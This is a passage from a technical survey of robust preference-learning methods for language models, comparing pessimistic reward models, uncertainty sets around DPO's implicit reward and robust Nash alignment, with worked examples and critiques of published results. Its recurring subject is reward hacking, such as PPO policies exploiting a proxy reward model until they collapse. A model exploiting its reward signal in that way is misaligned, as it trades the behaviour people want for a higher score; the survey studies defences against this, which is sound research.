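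Under the correlation condition, the lowest possible reward for a response falls roughly in proportion to 1/√π_ref(y|x). In the family of rewards behind the KL penalty, the largest loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_ref(y|x). If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the correlation condition puts no limit on that response's reward. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so the limit usually exists, but it can be very large.

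This makes the bound hard to use for long texts. Suppose each token multiplies the reference average of L² by 1.05, independently of the others. After 200 tokens, χ² is about 17,000, although the KL divergence is only about 5. At ρ = 0.4, the penalty is then about 120 standard deviations, far more than a realistic gain in proxy reward could offset.

Liu and colleagues estimate χ² by averaging L + 1/L − 2 over responses sampled from the policy. The average is correct with enough samples, but rare responses with huge values of L dominate it. In the 200-token example, a typical response has an L of about e⁵, or 150, so a small sample usually gives an estimate that is much too low. Training could then move the policy further than the guarantee supports.

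Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant at each prompt, which causes another problem because the researchers standardize rewards over all prompts together. Suppose 80% of the variance in both the proxy and the true reward comes from differences between prompts, and these differences are the same in both. Their correlation is then at least 0.8 even if the proxy ranks responses to the same prompt randomly. Centring both rewards at each prompt before measuring ρ would prevent this.

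### The difference from ORPO

The method builds on occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. For a standardized proxy, the two objectives are:

- ORPO: E_π[R̃] − √(1−ρ²) · √χ²
- Liu and colleagues, after dividing by ρ: E_π[R̃] − (√(1−ρ²)/ρ) · √(χ² − E_π[R̃]²)

ORPO penalizes every departure from the reference policy. The newer objective exempts the part of the departure explained by the proxy, because the correlation condition guarantees that this part increases the true reward. It penalizes the rest more heavily, with a coefficient of 2.3 instead of 0.92 at ρ = 0.4.

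ORPO's objective also gives a lower bound on the true improvement, but not the exact worst case. In the four-response example, it favours a policy that answers B, C and D about 7%, 33% and 60% of the time. That policy's worst case is 0.38, while the best worst case of any policy is 0.45.

### One experiment with a language model

Liu and colleagues used five test problems. Four are control tasks, such as merging traffic and dosing insulin. In the fifth, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and preferences. The proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and the gold reward model had 8 billion.

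The researchers compared their method with ORPO and with an ensemble that averages five 70-million-parameter reward models fine-tuned with different seeds. Their method achieved a higher worst-case reward than either, and they describe its true reward as competitive. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward.

The worst-case result is weak evidence because the method directly maximizes worst-case reward. The true reward is a better test, and the researchers claim much less there. In the control tasks, some of the advantage also came from estimating L more accurately, since ORPO's worst-case reward improved when the researchers gave it the same estimator. The reported worst case excludes situations that the reference policy never visited, where the theoretical worst case has no limit.

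To rule out implausible rewards, Liu and colleagues also tried a set containing only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The weights the adversary chooses show which features the policy is most vulnerable on. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features outside the list. They didn't use it for the language model, whose reward is a single score.

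### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

A correlation describes the comparisons only very loosely. The adversary's reward function in the table ranks C above D, even if thousands of labellers have preferred D. The alternative is to require the adversary's reward function to fit the comparisons.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, turn this condition into a method called pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). They start from an ordinary reward model and look for the reward function r that minimizes

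E[r under best-of-64 selection] − E[r under the reference policy] + w · loss(r)

The best-of-64 selection uses r itself, and loss(r) is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. In general, the adversary would face the best policy in some class. Among best-of-64 policies, selecting by r gives the highest average r, so there is no need to train a separate policy.

Each training step has three parts:

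1. A base model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the one with the highest score.
2. The reference policy writes one response to the same prompt.
3. A gradient step lowers the selected response's score relative to the reference response's, while the loss term discourages changes that fit the comparisons worse.

The objective subtracts the reference score, so the reward model can't reduce the objective by lowering all its scores equally. The weight w sets how pessimistic the reward model can be given the data. Xu and colleagues used w = 10.

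Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B equally often, and labellers prefer A in 60% of comparisons. An ordinary reward model scores A 0.41 points above B. Best-of-64 selection almost always picks A, so shrinking the gap lowers the objective until the worsening fit outweighs the benefit. At w = 10, this point is reached when the model predicts a 55% preference for A, which is a gap of 0.20. If labellers preferred A only 52% of the time, fine-tuning would remove the gap entirely. If a response appears in no comparisons, lowering its score does not directly worsen the fit.

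### PPO with and without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. They used the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model, each with and without a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The reference policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
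|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while PPO on the pessimistic one did well even at a KL divergence of 114. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removed rewards that the policy would otherwise have exploited. It also shows that a large distance from the reference policy isn't harmful in itself.

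The gain over ordinary RLHF is much smaller. With an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, RLHF had a win rate of 40.2%, 0.6 points below the best pessimistic run. Averaged over two seeds, the win rates were 41.4% for the pessimistic method and 40.5% for ordinary RLHF. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries to those of ordinary RLHF 57.2% of the time, and to those of DPO about 51% of the time.

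With a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward model produced a worse policy than the ordinary reward model did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty adds unnecessary caution and excludes good policies. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning shrinks real preferences along with false ones, which makes the reward less useful near the reference policy. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

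Fine-tuning also raised the win rate of best-of-n selection at n = 64, from 32.0% to 39.2%. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising at n = 128, so overoptimization had not begun. Fine-tuning must therefore have improved the ranking of responses in some way other than preventing overoptimization, perhaps by exposing the reward model to many new responses.

The researchers also trained policies to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The language model that labelled the comparisons also scored the results, so its score was the true reward. The pessimistic policy scored 98.3 in one run, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. But the pessimistic policy averaged 96.1 over two seeds, so its other run scored only about 93.9, below DPO.

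### What the guarantees require

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n selection with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√N for N comparisons. The proof requires that the reward model class contains the true reward, that training finds the exact minimum, and that the weight w grows in proportion to √N. If w is fixed at 10, the reward model shrinks a 60% preference to 55% no matter how many labellers confirm it.

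The theorem doesn't cover the PPO results. Best-of-64 selection corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2, while the successful PPO policy reached 114. Fine-tuning lowered scores directly only for responses that best-of-64 selection had picked, so the PPO policy's success depends on how the reward model generalized.

The proof also assumes that the fine-tuned reward function is the worst one for the final policy. This assumption can fail when responses tie. In the example with a 52% preference, fine-tuning gives A and B equal scores. If the final policy then always picks B, a reward function that favours A would be worse for it and fit the data better. The adversary tends to create such ties because it lowers the best response's score until it matches another's. In this example, the policy loses only 0.08 points by picking B.

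In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) start with the set of all reward functions whose loss on the comparisons is within a tolerance ζ of the lowest loss. The developer would train the policy to maximize its advantage over the data-collecting policy under whichever function in the set makes that advantage smallest. Searching this set exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Kang and Oh replace the limit on the loss with a penalty for higher loss.

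In their method, APPO, the adversary minimizes

E_π[r] − E_μ[r] + λ · D(r, r̂)

Here μ is the policy that produced the data and r̂ is the fitted reward model. D is the average absolute difference between the reward gap under r and the reward gap under r̂, taken over pairs of responses from μ. Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the adversary.

If the penalty is the ordinary preference loss, the adversary can make small changes to the reward with almost no penalty, because the loss is almost flat near its minimum. This is why PET shrinks even well-supported preferences when w is fixed. A penalty based on the absolute difference D instead rises in proportion to the change. Let C be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and under μ. The adversary can lower the best policy's advantage by at most C · D, and doing so adds a penalty of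 λ · D. If λ is greater than C, the adversary never gains by underrating the best policy.

Under this condition, Kang and Oh prove that having limited comparisons adds at most an amount proportional to C/√M to the policy's shortfall, where M is the number of comparisons. Other terms depend on the amount of unlabelled data and the number of training rounds. They assume that the model classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the value functions. They show that the ordinary loss with a fixed weight doesn't give their guarantee, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' theorem, in which the weight grows with the data.

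For language models, C can be so large that the bound is useless. If the best policy gives a particular answer half the time and the data-collecting policy gives it once in a million, C is at least 500,000.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight simulated robot tasks, not on language models, with both 500 and 1,000 comparisons per task. APPO had a higher success rate than a standard method using the same reward model in 8 of the 16 cases. The differences were large in both directions. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, while the standard method succeeded 0.3% of the time. At a sweeping task, APPO succeeded 27% of the time and the standard method 87%.

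### Choosing the correlation or the tolerance

To set ρ, a developer needs an independent measure of the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's responses. If careful ratings of 200 responses have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.68. Random rating errors lower the measured correlation, which makes the method more cautious, but a bias that the raters share with the reward model can raise the correlation and make the method less cautious.

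Liu and colleagues instead trained policies at nine values of ρ and kept the one with the highest worst-case reward, which for the language model was the policy trained at ρ = 0.4. This search doesn't need the true reward, so it can't reveal the actual correlation. They acknowledge that no principled method for choosing ρ exists yet.

Setting ρ too low makes training more cautious than necessary, but the bound still holds for any policy that raises the average proxy reward. Setting it too high can invalidate the bound. The next table shows the four-response example when the actual correlation is only 0.3.

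| Assumed ρ | Best policy (B, C, D) | Promised improvement | Worst case if ρ is actually 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17%, 33%, 50% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0%, 27%, 73% | 0.79 | −0.11 |

Choosing the fit tolerance ζ doesn't require new ratings, because statistical theory relates it to the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and one unknown reward gap between two responses, a 95% confidence interval corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.002 in the average loss. Neural reward models have no such standard value, and in practice the developer tunes a weight such as w or λ. Xu and colleagues took their weight from the settings used for DPO, where the corresponding number controls the KL penalty.

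If the tolerance is too small, the set may exclude the true reward. If it is too large, the adversary can choose a reward that lacks preferences the data support, and the policy learns little. When labels are biased, there may be no tolerance that avoids both problems. In the earlier length-bias example, labellers preferred A in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. If A is actually 0.5 points worse than B, the tolerance must be about 0.10 to include the true reward, roughly 50 times the statistical value. The set then allows any gap from −0.5 to 1.4, so the comparisons no longer show which response is better.

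The correlation condition handles this kind of error better, because it limits the total disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, whatever the cause. But it gives no extra protection to preferences that the data strongly support. A developer who trusts most of the labels could require both conditions, with a generous tolerance for the fit. The closed-form worst case would then no longer apply, so the developer would have to train the adversary alongside the policy.

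## Uncertainty sets when there is no separate reward model

Most of the methods described so far adjust the scores of a reward model. DPO has no separate reward model. Its reward is implicit in the policy and equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. A developer can make DPO robust by lowering this implicit reward for uncertain responses after training, or by changing the training loss to allow for errors in the preferences.

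### Intervals around the implicit reward

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response an interval of radius κ(x,y) around its estimated reward r̂(x,y). The intervals don't depend on one another, so the set is rectangular and the function-level and per-response minima agree. Whatever the policy, the worst case gives each response a reward of r̂ − κ. The best policy is

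π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r̂(x,y) − κ(x,y))/β) / Z′(x)

where Z′(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(x,y)/β) and then rescaled. At β = 0.1, a radius of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.14, and a radius of 0.3 gives 0.05. If all the responses to a prompt have the same radius, the factor cancels and the policy stays the same.

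Robust DPO can start from a trained DPO model. For a language model, one option is to sample several responses and choose among them with probabilities proportional to exp(−κ/β).

### Radii from a graph of comparisons

To set the radii, Ahmed, Wang and Wang build a graph for each prompt, in which the points are responses and a line joins any two that labellers compared. They then form a matrix L, in which each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving one response and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two responses.

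Suppose labellers compared A with B 100 times and B with C 4 times. The rows of L are (100, −100, 0), (−100, 104, −4) and (0, −4, 4). For any vector v of reward errors,

vᵀLv = 100 · (v_A − v_B)² + 4 · (v_B − v_C)²

The condition vᵀLv ≤ b² defines an ellipsoid, as in the methods based on embeddings, but with one coordinate per response. To fix the free constant, the researchers require the rewards to sum to zero. The radius of each response is then b times the square root of its diagonal entry in L†, the pseudoinverse of L. (L has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every reward leaves vᵀLv unchanged.)

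The table uses b = 1 and β = 0.1 and assumes that the DPO policy gives each response a probability of one third.

| Response | Comparisons | Entry in L† | Radius κ | Probability under Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 43% |
| B | 104 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 48% |
| C | 4 | 0.112 | 0.33 | 9% |

C loses most of its probability because labellers rarely compared it. Including C also widens the intervals for A and B, because the three rewards have to sum to zero and an error in C's reward therefore shifts the other two. Without C, the intervals for A and B would each have a radius of 0.05.

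Ahmed, Wang and Wang prove that the intervals contain the true rewards with high probability, but the b in their theorem is very large. With three responses, rewards between −1 and 1, 95% confidence and an unspecified constant set to 1, b is about 23. The radii then run from 4 to 8, so each interval covers the whole range of possible rewards.

The graph also helps little with typical preference data, where many prompts have only one comparison. When a graph has only two responses, their radii are always equal, so the factor cancels. Adding a third response that nobody compared leaves the graph disconnected, and the theorem requires a connected graph. To estimate that response's reward, a developer has to share information between prompts, as the embedding methods do.

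### Tests of Robust DPO

The first test of Robust DPO was in a gridworld where an agent chooses between risky and safe actions. Some actions had far more comparisons than others. When the environment's randomness was doubled, Robust DPO had a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and 73% fewer constraint violations. The paper gives no error bars. The gain may reflect general caution, because doubling the randomness changes the transitions, while the uncertainty set covers errors in the reward.

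The language-model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B and the HH-RLHF preference data. Accuracy at identifying the preferred response was 0.58 both before and after reweighting. The 95% interval for DPO, 0.48 to 0.67, includes chance accuracy (0.5), and its width suggests that the test set had only about 100 pairs. The radii came from an ambiguity score based on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, not from a comparison graph.

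Reweighting increased the average gap from 21.97 to as much as 23.05, which the paper presents as support for the method. But the paper interprets smaller gaps in the gridworld as a sign of pessimism, so it's unclear why a larger gap should support the method here. The test did not assess newly generated responses. It shows that mild reweighting did not reduce accuracy on this small sample, but it provides very little evidence about robustness.

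### Correcting preferences with a known error rate

A developer can instead treat the preference labels as uncertain. Early work assumed a known rate of random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, considered labels that are wrong with probability ε, which must be below one half. If ℓ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label, their corrected loss is

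[(1 − ε)·ℓ − ε·ℓ′] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random label errors, equals the loss on clean labels, as with the backward correction for verifiers. The bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels reversed. With 40% of labels reversed, this factor is 5, so the same accuracy requires about 25 times as much data as with clean labels.

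In a test on positive film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88. The corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The researchers knew the error rate in that test, but in practice they suggest choosing ε by cross-validation.

### A set around each preference probability

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, don't assume a known error rate. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂. The adversary may replace q with any probability p for which

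(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

Let h be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The expected loss is −p·log σ(h) − (1 − p)·log σ(−h), which changes linearly with p. The adversary therefore moves p as far as allowed against the policy's current preference. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, the loss becomes

DPO loss at q + √(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |h|

The new term penalizes any gap between the two implicit rewards, most heavily when q is near one half. It needs no extra network and almost no extra computation.

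If the policy could fit each pair separately, it would match the probability in the allowed range that is closest to one half. With ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Estimated preference q | Fitted preference | Reward gap under DPO | Reward gap under DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 80% | 67% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 88% | 2.94 | 2.00 |

Any preference weaker than 65% has no effect, because the adversary can move it to 50%. Correcting for a known error rate strengthens preferences instead. If 70% of labels favour y₁ and 20% of labels are wrong, the corrected preference is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 = 83%, while DPO-PRO lowers the original 70% to 56%. DPO-PRO is for cases where the error rate is unknown and the estimated preference could be too high or too low.

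DPO-PRO needs a preference probability q for each pair, which developers can get from several annotators, repeated queries to a language-model judge, or a reward model. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the uncertainty set contains only q, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. For that case, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε, which gives every pair the same penalty weight.

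The width of the set doesn't depend on how many votes went into q. The usual 95% interval for n independent votes corresponds to ρ = 3.84/n, so ρ = 0.1 is right for about 38 votes, while 10 votes would require ρ = 0.38. A judge that is consistently wrong is a bigger problem, because its q will be close to 0 or 1, where the set is narrowest. DPO-PRO therefore barely protects against a bias that the votes share.

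Later work extends these sets beyond single pairs. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) covers errors in rankings of several responses. *TPO* (2026) combines uncertainty about labels with uncertainty about prompts and groups of people. It likewise finds that a larger uncertainty set for labels reduces the reward gap that training aims for.

### The difference from a set over the whole dataset

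Other robust versions of DPO let the adversary change the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. One is DrDPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). Kim and colleagues describe its adversary as reweighting the training examples, within a limit on KL divergence, and putting more weight on those with a high loss.

Giving more weight to high-loss pairs can help when an important kind of prompt is rare in the data. Kim and colleagues object that it can also make the policy concentrate on prompts and responses that hardly matter in practice. It can also amplify label errors, because a mislabelled pair often has a high loss. If the weights are proportional to exp(loss), a pair with a loss of 2 gets about six times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. DPO-PRO keeps the weights unchanged and adjusts only the preference probability within each pair.

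### How DPO-PRO performed with noisy labels

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They took the true preference probabilities q\* from a reward model and mixed them with the reversed preferences: q = (1 − α)·q\* + α·(1 − q\*). The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat the preferred response in the dataset, as judged first by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

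| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |

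The paper states that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level when scored by the reward model, but its figures show both DPO and DrDPO doing better than all three versions of DPO-PRO at α = 0.3. GPT-4o-mini also favoured DrDPO at α = 0 and 0.3.

DPO-PRO led on both measures only at α = 0.6, an odd test because it reverses every preference. A true preference of 90% becomes 42%, and no preference in either direction is stronger than 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the method treats any preference weaker than 65% as no preference, so the loss is lowest when the policy stays at the reference policy. The method did better here because it learned less from misleading labels. Stopping DPO early might do as well, and the results table doesn't include the starting policy for comparison.

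In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in an Indian maternal health programme. With noise added to the labels (α = 0.3), DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, DrDPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. Noise should not make the labels more useful, so DPO-PRO's improvement of almost 29 points when noise was added suggests that chance had a large effect.

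### When no single reward explains the preferences

DPO and DPO-PRO both assume that preferences come from a reward function. But a group of people can have preferences that no reward function reproduces. For example, if most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, the reward of A would have to be higher than itself.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore works directly with the probability that people prefer one response to another. It builds on Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. If we ignore the KL penalties, each policy is trained to write responses that people prefer to the other's. At the equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing, and people prefer the trained policy's responses to any other policy's at least half the time.

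The robust version adds an adversary who may alter the preferences. Let p\*ᵢⱼ be the estimated probability that people prefer response i to response j. The set contains all probabilities pᵢⱼ for which

sum over pairs of KL(pᵢⱼ ‖ p\*ᵢⱼ) ≤ ρ

where each term compares two yes-or-no distributions. All the pairs for a prompt share one budget, so the set is not rectangular and the adversary has to choose which preferences to change. Moving a 53% preference to 50% uses 0.002 of the budget, while moving an 80% preference to 50% uses 0.22. The adversary can therefore reverse narrow majorities almost for free. The trained policy π maximises

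min over ν and p of { P_p(π beats ν) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(ν ‖ π_ref) }

Here ν is the rival policy and τ is the weight of the KL penalties. The two policies no longer have equal roles, because the adversary always alters the preferences in the rival's favour.

Solving this exactly is too hard in general, but it can be approximated with four players. Two are the policies, π and ν, the third sets the preferences, and the fourth sets a penalty γ for using the budget. For a given γ, the third player lowers the log-odds of i beating j by (πᵢνⱼ − πⱼνᵢ)/γ. The reduction is largest when π often chooses i and ν often chooses j.

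The researchers prove that their algorithm approaches a solution of the four-player game when the list of responses is finite. Unless a further assumption about γ holds, the resulting policy may fall short of the best worst-case value by at least ρ/(4τ). For ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which they used in an experiment, this minimum is 1, the full range of a win rate. They acknowledge that they did not verify the guarantees in any of their experiments.

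### Results for robust Nash alignment

The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each and circular preferences, one of them very weak. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues compared robust training with NashMD, which solves the game for the estimated preferences alone. At ρ = 0.2, robust training raised the worst-case value on all 60 prompts, by 0.031 on average, and closed 96% of the gap to the best possible value. But policies trained with a larger set, at ρ = 0.4, were worse than NashMD when the preferences could change only slightly.

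In the second experiment, policies chose among eight continuations of a film review, with preferences from three simulated groups of readers. The researchers altered the preferences at random and counted how often the robust policy had at least an even chance of beating NashMD. With τ = 0.01 and a training radius of 0.01, it did so for 98.6% of small changes and 84.4% of large ones. This measure counts ties as wins, so an exact copy of NashMD's policy would score 100%. That may be why smaller training radii gave higher scores, even for large changes.

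The third experiment trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. The estimated preferences came either from PairRM, a model that reads both summaries together, or from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Three other language models judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the robust policy's summary to NashMD's. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

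| Source of preferences | Policy | Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| PairRM | Qwen 1.5B | 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen 1.5B | 0.05 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 0.01 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
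| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 0.05 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 58.3% |

The robust policy clearly won 13 of the 18 comparisons and clearly lost one. It won all nine comparisons at the larger radius. The judges were not involved in training, so this is better evidence than the other two experiments.

The results provide little evidence on whether dropping the reward function helps, because PairRM's preferences were circular for only 1.4% of the triples tested. It's also unclear how much the uncertainty set contributed, because the robust method trains a separate rival, while the language-model version of NashMD trains against a mixture of the current and reference policies. A run with a trained rival and fixed preferences would separate the effect of the rival from that of the uncertainty set, but the paper doesn't report one.

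## Checking whether the uncertainty set helped

Most tests of robust training, like those of robust Nash alignment, don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty set. A policy can score higher for other reasons. For example, it may have stayed closer to the reference policy, or averaging several reward models may have made the nominal reward more accurate. The table lists five questions that help rule out such explanations.

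| Question | What to compare | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the uncertainty predict reward errors? | Uncertainty and error on the trained policy's responses | The set is narrow where the reward is wrong |
| Does the gain survive at equal KL divergence? | Ordinary training at several values of β | The set only kept the policy closer to the reference |
| Does pessimism beat a better reward at equal cost? | The ensemble's mean, or one larger reward model | The gain came from averaging or extra compute |
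| Do people agree with the gold model? | Blind human comparisons of trained policies | The policy exploits the gold model too |
| Is the policy too cautious? | Good responses that the reference policy rarely writes | Training rejects good but unusual answers |

### Whether the uncertainty predicts reward errors

An uncertainty set protects against an error only if it is wide for the responses that the reward model gets wrong. *RewardUQ* measures this on pairs of responses where the better one is known. The reward model gives each response an interval, and its prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Confident mistakes are the worst outcome, because every reward function within the intervals then ranks the worse response first.

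Suppose a developer checks 1,000 pairs from the reference policy and 1,000 from the trained policy:

| Reward model's prediction | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 400 | 350 |
| Correct but not confident | 300 | 200 |
| Wrong but not confident | 260 | 200 |
| Wrong and confident | 40 | 250 |

The reward model's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, but the number of confident predictions rises from 440 to 600. A useful uncertainty estimate would make the model less confident on the trained policy's responses.

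*RewardUQ* combines these results into one score. Let a be the accuracy, c the share of pairs with a correct and confident prediction, and w the share with a wrong and confident one. The score is

c / (a + 0.2·(1 − a)) − w / ((1 − a) + 0.2·a)

In the example, it falls from 0.44 to 0.10. A second measure checks whether the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability agree with how often people prefer the response. It penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that gives every pair a range from 0 to 1 gets a perfect score. A developer therefore needs both measures.

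The pairs should come from a single checkpoint, because error and uncertainty can both grow with training, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' test of AdvPO.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran part of such a test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They sampled responses from the policy as it trained, had a gold model label pairs of them, and measured how well the proxy reward model predicted those labels. Their method has no uncertainty set, but a developer who uses one could check the set's width on the same pairs.

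### Comparing policies at the same KL divergence

Taking a minimum over reward functions usually compresses the differences between rewards, which can act like a larger β. The simplest case is a reward multiplied by one half:

E[r/2] − β · KL = ½ · (E[r] − 2β · KL)

The factor of ½ in front doesn't change which policy is best, so halving the reward is equivalent to doubling β. This adds no information about the reward's errors, but it can still make training appear more robust.

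For example, suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy then has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). Let d be the square root of this divergence, and suppose the gold score is d · (1 − 0.2d), which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. At β = 0.177, the results are:

| Reward used in training | KL divergence | Gold score |
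|---|---|---|
| Full proxy reward | 16 | 0.8 |
| Half the proxy reward | 4 | 1.2 |

Halving the reward raises the gold score by 50%, but the developer could have got the same result by training on the full reward at β = 0.354. A fair comparison therefore requires training the ordinary method at several values of β and plotting the gold score against the KL divergence. The uncertainty set has helped if the policies trained with it lie above that curve. Yan and colleagues didn't report KL divergences, so their benchmark gains can't be judged this way.

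The problem doesn't arise in best-of-n selection, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged. If there are no ties, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n whatever score the developer uses, so methods compared at the same n already have the same KL divergence.

Ackermann and colleagues made this kind of comparison for reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. If training reaches the optimum each time, the policy after i rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(i·r/β). A single round with a penalty weight of β/i would produce the same policy, so resets might do no more than weaken the penalty.

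The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Resets produced better gold scores than any fixed β they tried. With tuned settings, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. Resets made little difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which won 82.0% of the time with them and 82.5% without. Resets also take many more training steps, so the runs compared at equal KL divergence did not use equal compute.

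### Averaging or a better reward model at equal cost

Scoring a response with five reward models of 7 billion parameters takes about as much compute as scoring it with one model of 35 billion, so a robust method that uses the ensemble should beat the larger single model. It should also beat the mean of its own ensemble, because comparing it only with one ensemble member would attribute the benefits of averaging to pessimism. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs with noisy labels, averaging alone accounted for most of the improvement.

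The weight of the KL penalty, β, also affects this comparison. In Hahami and colleagues' formula, the main correction to the mean is the variance divided by 2β. If the variance is 0.04, the correction is 0.2 points at β = 0.1 but only 0.02 at β = 1. They conclude that the mean is close to optimal under a strong KL penalty, so an experiment with a large β is unlikely to show much benefit from pessimism.

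The ensemble's overhead also matters when the policy generates new responses throughout training, because the ensemble has to score all of them. Pan and colleagues consider it prohibitive for large language models.

### Caution-based best-of-n selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with a second network, the predictor. Their method has three steps:

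1. Run ordinary responses through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the output, a list of features.
2. Train the predictor to reproduce those features from the prompt and response.
3. For each new response, use the squared difference between the predicted and actual features as the uncertainty, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

The predictor was trained only on typical responses, so its error should be larger on unusual ones. Subtracting the uncertainty from a response's score gives the lowest value in an interval around that score. Caution therefore amounts to taking the minimum over an uncertainty set for each response, although nothing guarantees that the true reward lies in the interval.

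Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on Llama's answers to training problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set. They tested the method on other GSM8K problems, on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

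| Answer selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Lowest uncertainty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

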